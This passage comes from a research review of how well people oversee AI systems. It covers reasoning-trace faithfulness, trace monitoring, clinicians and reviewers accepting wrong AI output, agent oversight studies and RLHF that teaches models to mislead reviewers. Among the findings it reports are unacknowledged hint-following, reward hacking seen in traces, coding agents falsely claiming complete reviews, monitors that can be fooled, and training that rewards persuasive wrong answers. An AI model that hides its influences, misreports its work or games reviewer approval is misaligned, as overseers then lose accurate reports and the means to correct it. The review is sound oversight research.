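| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

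The best-supported difference is between plain text and a plan. The percentages imply that 21 of 22 people located the error in plain text, and probably 12 of 21 did when the solution followed a plan. That gap is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.005, treating the judgments as independent). A plan may make errors harder to find because the reader has to compare each step with it, though the study didn't test this.

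The case against splitting a problem into smaller ones is much weaker. People located errors in that format almost as often as in plain text (19 of 21). More people saw errors that weren't there, apparently 5 of 24 compared with 2 of 26, but that difference could easily be chance. The template's low score is also hard to interpret because, for the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the templates and the series of smaller problems. People who read templates therefore faced a different mix of errors from people who read plain text.

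Participants were partly right about what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to notice, the largest group (16 of 50) chose plain text. The largest groups chose the series of smaller problems for locating an error and for evaluating the reasoning critically, but that format had the most false alarms.

Participants also disagreed about which step of a trace led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

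### Which sentence made the difference?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. To identify the actual influences, they deleted one sentence from a trace, kept all the others up to a target sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation couldn't explain the change. A language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers excluded borderline cases.

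DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 produced the traces while solving grade-school mathematics problems. For each of 50 target sentences, 80 people with university degrees tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without the influencing sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

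One example shows why the task is hard. The question describes a runner who does three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts looking for something else first. A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it mentions the 60 meters. But the model can write the target without that sentence, because the original question is still part of its input and also gives the distance.

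This example also shows a limit of the measure. If two sentences supply the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, even if deleting both would make the model fail. The measure can therefore assign no influence to a sentence that contains essential information and a great deal to one that only sets the order of work. It also captures influence on the next sentence, which may have little to do with influence on the final answer. Readers who chose the sentence with the 60 meters misunderstood how the model would behave, but they may have understood the mathematics.

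A reviewer can check whether an argument is sound without passing this test. She can confirm that three sprints of 60 meters, three times a week, make 540 meters without knowing which sentence prompted which. The ability matters when she treats the trace as evidence of why the model gave its answer. Suppose the forensic software's trace mentions both a suspect's unusual punctuation and his criminal record. The analyst may think the punctuation decided the match, even though the software would have proposed someone else without the record. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that she can't find this out by reading the trace closely. She would have to remove the record from the software's input and run the comparison again.

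Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, worse than guessing, on traces from Qwen3. Some models' traces may therefore mislead readers about influence more than others, though each score comes from about 25 questions.

### Influences that the trace doesn't mention

The analyst can at least ask whether the criminal record mattered, because it appears in the trace. Researchers have also studied influences that are missing from the trace. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested in the question, for instance one attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Many tests of faithfulness now follow this pattern. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, select the cases where its answer changes to the hinted one, and look for an acknowledgment of the hint in the trace.

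Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced it and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a reliable sign of openness.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest for hints about the model's own earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that reported someone's opinion (53.9%). Faithfulness therefore seems to vary a great deal between models and types of hint, and one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to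 13 percentage points.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the traces with the answers a user would see in about 10,500 cases where the model had followed a hint to a wrong answer, searching both for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

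Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the traces. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers the trace. But the traces were probably less revealing than the table suggests. Young searched for words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and a model can mention a hint in its trace without acknowledging that it affected the answer.

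Suppose a detective uploads the case files with a note naming his preferred suspect. The software proposes that suspect, and its trace discusses only writing style. If the note influenced the result, the trace has the kind of gap that Park and colleagues' participants found hardest to notice. This gap is even harder for the analyst to notice, because the argument about writing style might be complete and persuasive without the note.

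*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that affected the answer, because the hint may have worked by changing the reasoning. In one of its examples, the model stopped considering options such as glaciers and grasslands after it received a hint, and went on to the answer that the hint suggested. On this view, the trace could accurately record the steps that led to the answer. It still wouldn't tell a reviewer why the model had skipped the other options, which she would need to know to correct for the hint.

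Other evidence shows that traces do affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' traces to steer the models away from something they normally included in more than 99% of their responses. DeepSeek-R1 then included it in 26% or 44% of responses, depending on the inserted text, and two Qwen models in less than 15%. A trace can therefore help produce an answer and still omit other things that influenced it.

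### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A trace that leaves nothing out may still contain wrong steps. Measuring how often this happens is usually hard because a person or another model has to judge each step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using artificial word problems whose solutions a computer program can check line by line. They trained a small model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on problems that included longer ones.

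| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Correct answers nearly always came with a valid trace on familiar problems, but almost a third of those on the hardest problems came with an invalid one, even though the model's training data contained no invalid traces. A reviewer who has found many routine traces sound therefore can't assume that traces for unusual cases will be sound too.

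Some errors were easy to overlook. In one of the paper's problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 sections of intestine. To count a manatee's organs, the model should add 21 glands to 18 sections of intestine. If it uses the 21 manatees instead of the 21 glands, the arithmetic is still correct, but the step makes no sense. On the hardest problems, just over half of the invalid traces that led to correct answers contained no errors of form or arithmetic. The program detected their flaws only by comparing them with the problem, so a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have approved them.

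These results also suggest that a flaw in a trace is useful evidence against the answer. If we assume that every wrong answer on the hardest problems came with an invalid trace, about 30% of the invalid traces still led to a correct answer. Finding a flaw would then lower the probability that the answer is right from 58% to about 30%. But a reviewer who rejected every answer with a flawed trace would reject many correct ones.

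Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that began with scrambled text. One of these models learned to write a jumble of words and numbers in place of roughly the first 30% of its steps, then write the rest normally. It solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, while a model that wrote no trace solved 25%. This shows that text can help a model reach the right answer without giving a reader an argument to follow. It isn't evidence of a subtle reasoning error, because the jumble guaranteed that the model's traces would fail the check. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to the most advanced models, which are far larger and train on ordinary language.

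*ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports part of this picture in larger models. It mapped how the steps in the models' traces depend on one another and found that most of the errors played no part in the final answer. Often, the model made a mistake, abandoned that line of reasoning and reached its answer another way. The trace that placed Miami in California but correctly concluded that the city isn't on the West Coast may be a similar case.

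This complicates the studies with planted errors. Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues treat finding an error as success, which is right if the task is to judge the reasoning, but an overseer usually has to judge the answer. After finding an error in a long trace, she has to work out whether the conclusion depended on it, and Levy and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at recognizing which parts of a trace the later parts depend on. She may do better to ignore the model's process and check whether the argument still supports the answer without the faulty step.

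### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace can be useful for safety even if it is incomplete. The paper focuses mainly on catching models that intend to misbehave. When models have manipulated data or exploited flaws in their training tasks, their traces have often included statements such as "Let's hack". A reader who finds such a statement has good reason to investigate, whatever else the trace leaves out.

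Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and an incriminating sentence appears in 40% of the traces from those tasks and 1% of the rest. Finding such a sentence raises the probability of misbehavior from 1% to 29%, while finding none lowers it only to 0.6%. The trace is useful here as a warning, but offers little reassurance when it looks clean. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction and caution against a false sense of safety.

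They also give a reason to expect traces to contain important information. The models in wide use when they wrote could perform only a limited number of calculations in sequence before producing the next piece of text. To solve a problem that needed more, a model had to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. For hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the trace, though some may not, and a reader may not understand what does. The argument doesn't apply to harmful acts that take little reasoning.

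The hint experiments are a weak objection to this argument because a model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without any long calculation, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. But for the forensic analyst, the hint experiments may be more relevant than the argument about hard tasks. A detective's note could sway the software as easily as a professor's opinion sways a model in those experiments, without any complicated plan that the trace could reveal.

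Guan and colleagues measured the usefulness of traces more directly, by testing how well a monitor could use them to predict properties of an AI's behavior, such as whether an action might be harmful. Longer traces generally made this easier, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). A long trace can omit one influence and still contain many clues about the model's behavior, so this result is consistent with the finding that unfaithful traces tend to be longer. Length doesn't tire an automated monitor, but some of the people who read full traces in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment complained about it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes judging traces by whether a person could follow them and whether they contain the reasoning that the answer required.

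Traces may be becoming less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models, and able to complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remain legible and informative. The argument that hard tasks force models to write down their reasoning will apply to fewer tasks if models can do more without a trace.

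*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat evidence that a trace is faithful as evidence that a monitor can use it, or the reverse. If a model's reasoning contains a mistake that the reader can't recognize, the trace will mislead her even if it reports that reasoning accurately.

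In one example, a model was looking for security flaws in a program that reserves memory and copies text into it. The model claimed that a special character in the text would make the program reserve too little space. This was wrong, because the program stops copying at the same character where it stops measuring the text, so it reserves enough space. But the claim sounds plausible, and a panel of three AI judges accepted it even though they had the correct answer for reference. Across 59 such cases, the panel chose the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Two people with the same information agreed with each other much more often than the panel agreed with either of them, so the traces weren't impossible to judge.

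This doesn't show that the panel failed on faithful traces. To test faithfulness, Li and colleagues disabled a pattern in the model's internal activity that they had linked to identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they disabled random patterns. They describe this result as relevant to faithfulness but not proof of it. The point doesn't depend on the experiment, because an honest account of a bad argument can clearly fool someone who doesn't know the subject.

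Their other example shows how a monitor's success can mislead. A model answered questions that came with a false claim about an expert's opinion, and an AI monitor had to tell which answers the claim had changed. It was right in all 22 cases. But every changed answer was the wrong one that the expert supposedly endorsed, and every unchanged answer was correct. The monitor also had the correct answers, so it could have scored 100% by comparing them with the model's answers, without reading the reasoning. An organization that wants to know whether traces help its reviewers would have to compare reviewers who see them with reviewers who see only the answers, using cases in which the answer alone doesn't reveal the problem.

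## Do professionals do better when they review real cases and AI agents' work?

Most participants in the experiments on explanations and reasoning traces were students or online workers, and many of the tasks were puzzles. In studies closer to real work, doctors, innovation experts and technology workers still accepted many wrong AI outputs, even though professionals know more about their field and have more to lose by approving a mistake. Explanations rarely made them better at rejecting the wrong outputs.

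### Radiologists who discount the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of real patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

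Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, much as the students who estimated the dates of historical events discounted advice. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, even though both came from the same image.

These mistakes can cancel each other out or add up. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone reads the X-ray. The radiologist's reading favors pneumonia by 2 to 1 and the AI's prediction favors it by 4 to 1, but the AI's prediction already reflects everything she noticed. She should therefore adopt the AI's odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she treats the AI's evidence as worth only 2 to 1 and multiplies it by her own, she also gets 4 to 1, so her mistakes cancel. Now suppose her own reading is 2 to 1 against pneumonia. The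 right answer is still 80%, but the same two mistakes give her 50%. Her error is largest when she and the AI disagree, which is when her decision matters most.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. That might give the most accurate diagnoses on average, but radiologists can't catch the AI's mistakes in cases they never see.

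### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The radiologists relied on the AI too little, but doctors can also rely on it too much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. For some patients they saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

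Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations often highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. But the explanations reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from slightly more harm to about seven points less, so the explanations may have been moderately useful, though they clearly didn't remove the problem.

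Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than ordinary ones raised it. If clinicians always reacted as they did in this study, predictions without explanations would lower overall accuracy once more than about one in five came from the biased model. With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three.

Doctors have also followed wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% on average, compared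 with 85% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If the three altered recommendations account for the whole difference, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of the gap is the benefit that the other physicians missed. The trial can't show how much worse those physicians did than they would have done without advice. It does show that a course in critical evaluation is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice, though untrained physicians might have done even worse.

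According to Digital Health Insights (2026), a newer study in *Nature Medicine* compared kinds of AI help for primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosing skin lesions from images. The help ranged from a bare AI prediction to an explanation written by a language model. The results indicate that adding an explanation can do more harm than good in some situations.

### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

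The most direct test of written justifications on professional material used submissions to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas that address social problems. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 real submissions, making 3,002 decisions in total. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's recommendations, and one saw the same recommendations with written justifications. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners.

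Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the same verdict as the AI than evaluators without it, according to the version of the abstract that Ethical Psychology (2025) reprints. Because the comparison is with unaided evaluators, this figure excludes agreement that would have happened anyway. The AI's influence was strongest when it recommended rejection.

Written reasons made people follow the AI even more often. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that on subjective criteria, where evaluators have to use their own judgment, they followed recommendations with reasons 12 points more often than those without. The effect held for both experts and non-experts.

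The extra agreement didn't improve decisions. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, but the group given written reasons did no better than the group given only recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version as finding that recommendations improved decision quality only when given without reasons. If so, adding reasons cancelled out the benefit of the recommendations.

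The harm came mainly from evaluators rejecting good ideas on the AI's advice. Lane and colleagues attribute it to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person sees that a recommendation is wrong and goes against it. They think evaluators read the AI's reasons instead of checking the submission for themselves. A "good" idea here means one that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. Such panels can be wrong, and nobody knows which of the 48 ideas would have succeeded.

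Even so, wrongful rejections are a particular problem for oversight. Someone will probably re-examine a weak idea in the next round if an evaluator advances it, but if she rejects a strong one, no one reviews it again and she never learns of her mistake. An AI that argues well for rejection could therefore do harm for years without anyone noticing.

The result resembles the hiring experiment, where people who read an AI's reasoning made less use of their private knowledge.

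### Reviewing what an agent did

A reviewer can examine an X-ray or a funding application as a single item. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files and running programs, so its reviewer may have to judge the result from a long record of what it did.

That record often contains the evidence she needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Anthropic's Claude analyzed the runs and no person checked a sample of its work, so the exact counts are uncertain. A human reader might have noticed what the agents ignored, but Claude judged that human review would have reached the mistake in only 31 of the 95 runs.

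An agent's account of its work can also be false. Wang and colleagues cite research by Smyth and colleagues, who found that in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes in such records and whether a better display would help. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web on a user's behalf and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

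In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed this, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

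The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots as evidence, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. But each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the checklist.

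Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, and a flowchart draws attention to the plan. This fits the earlier finding that people located fewer planted errors when a solution followed a plan, a format many of them preferred.

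For the third study, the researchers compared the original display with one they built, which linked a checklist to the full record. Each of twelve new participants judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each display. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
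| Accepted wrong answers | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but people caught no more wrong answers. The whole improvement came from two right answers that people would otherwise have rejected. People who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster, though with so few participants this could be chance.

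The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an organization could have used confidence to choose which approvals to recheck. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The checklist may have caused this, because it showed a green check mark whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is weak, since the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a very large one, but such a rise is a plausible side effect of any display that restates an agent's claims more clearly.

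### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested oversight on tasks with more definite answers. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks and faulty code that failed an automatic check on two others. On the remaining two, its code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

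The participants weren't professional reviewers. The tasks were in Python, and the researchers required only basic knowledge of the language. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, such as running the code or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But many of these extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero.

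The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects. They did one set of three tasks, learned how their solutions had fared, and then did a second set.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
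| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often in the second round, but they recognized and fixed far more defects. This is the best evidence in these studies that reviewers can learn. Half of the participants did the task sets in the opposite order, so easier tasks in the second round don't explain the improvement. Practice, feedback or suspicion may explain it. One participant said that failing a task in the first round made them think the questions might contain a trap. A reviewer at work, where most code is sound and nobody plants defects, has less reason to stay suspicious.

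More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helps an overseer more than knowing the tool.

People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that spending longer helps, because someone who finds a defect then has to fix it. People's own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly informative. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten felt they had been more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than others.

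A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern is real, an obvious mistake once a month will do little to keep an agent's overseer alert.

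### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

These experiments lasted about an hour or two, whereas overseers may do the job for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent repeatedly asks for approval, mostly for harmless actions, so the overseer starts approving requests without much thought. She also does less of the underlying work, so she loses the skill she needs to recognize a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she argued that operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of their work.

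Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make it easier to approve work without reading it.

Some of this already happens. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The participants who supervised the coding agent made the assumption about tests even though the researchers had warned them about it. But these shortcuts don't show that people's skills have declined, because people whose skills haven't declined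 also take them when checking is tedious.

The evidence for lasting decline is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at catching an AI's mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centers did without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22% afterward. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

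Mitchell and colleagues disagree that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Nor do they think better explanations and reasoning traces will solve the problem, because a tired or unskilled overseer can't make good use of them. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make overseers unnecessary, partly because the feedback used to align it would come from people who prefer agreeable and confident output.

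Some evidence suggests that people can cope. The participants with the coding agent fixed nearly twice as many defects after one round of feedback. Those who often delegated work to agents did no worse than the rest, but they may have been more capable to begin with, so this is weak evidence against a decline. Organizations can also make the job more manageable. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in actual use, which found that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An overseer can plausibly follow that many steps.

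But short runs also give up much of what makes agents useful, and the amount of human review a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy alone. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

So the studies suggest that people become less careful when nothing appears to be wrong, but they don't show that oversight always degrades the overseer. Whether overseers also lose skill probably depends on how much of the original work they still do. To find out, researchers would need to follow them for months and regularly test them on cases with known mistakes, ideally with and without AI help.

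### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include some systems that police use to assess evidence, so the forensic analyst's software would probably count. Under Article 14, the company that provides a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

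Article 14 also requires a system's provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. But awareness may not change much. The physicians in Pakistan still missed many mistakes after studying how to evaluate AI output critically, and so did the people supervising the coding agent, who knew that its checks were incomplete.

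The article doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer should be able to catch, so a provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without testing whether reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. It also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, which the radiologists made when they gave accurate predictions too little weight. An overseer warned only about automation bias might reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

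Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if both first read the same persuasive explanation from the AI, because they may well make the same mistakes.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as policing and hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

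## Can training make AI reasoning easier or harder for people to judge?

Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers' approvals can also shape the AI. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scores depend on people's approval, training rewards anything that makes people approve, including features unrelated to being right. Training can also make reasoning easier to judge, but only if the developer rewards that.

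### Two ways to win approval

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of plainly wrong ones, and 80% of wrong ones that come with a good argument. A model starts out right half the time, and all its wrong answers are plainly wrong, so the reviewer accepts 65% of its answers.

On a question it gets wrong, the model can raise its chance of approval from 40% to 90% by learning the right answer, or to 80% by learning to argue well for the wrong one. Arguing well therefore earns four-fifths of the extra reward, and it is the only way to earn any if the question is too hard for the model. A model that is right half the time and learned to argue well for all its wrong answers would get 85% approval without becoming more accurate. If it didn't argue well for its wrong answers, it would have to be right 90% of the time to get the same approval.

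From then on, training does little to correct the model's mistakes, because replacing a well-argued wrong answer with a right one adds only 10 points of approval instead of 50. The reviewer's approval also becomes weaker evidence, since an answer she approves now has a 53% chance of being right, down from 69% before training. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, has dropped from 1.53 to 0.44, although she reads as carefully as before.

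Training can produce persuasive writing even when nobody asks for it, whereas researchers requested it in some of the experiments on explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and use its scores so that a person doesn't have to judge every output. The reward model can learn people's systematic errors and add some of its own.

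### A well-known experiment and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged the work of small language models before and after the models had this kind of training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it.

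For the reading task, the researchers tried a specialized reward model, based on judgments of similar arguments, and a general one, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because reviewers in a pilot study mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The table shows the results. Its figures for acceptance of wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

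| | Reading, specialized reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgments, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

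The models' accuracy barely changed. In the programming task, approvals and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount, which implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

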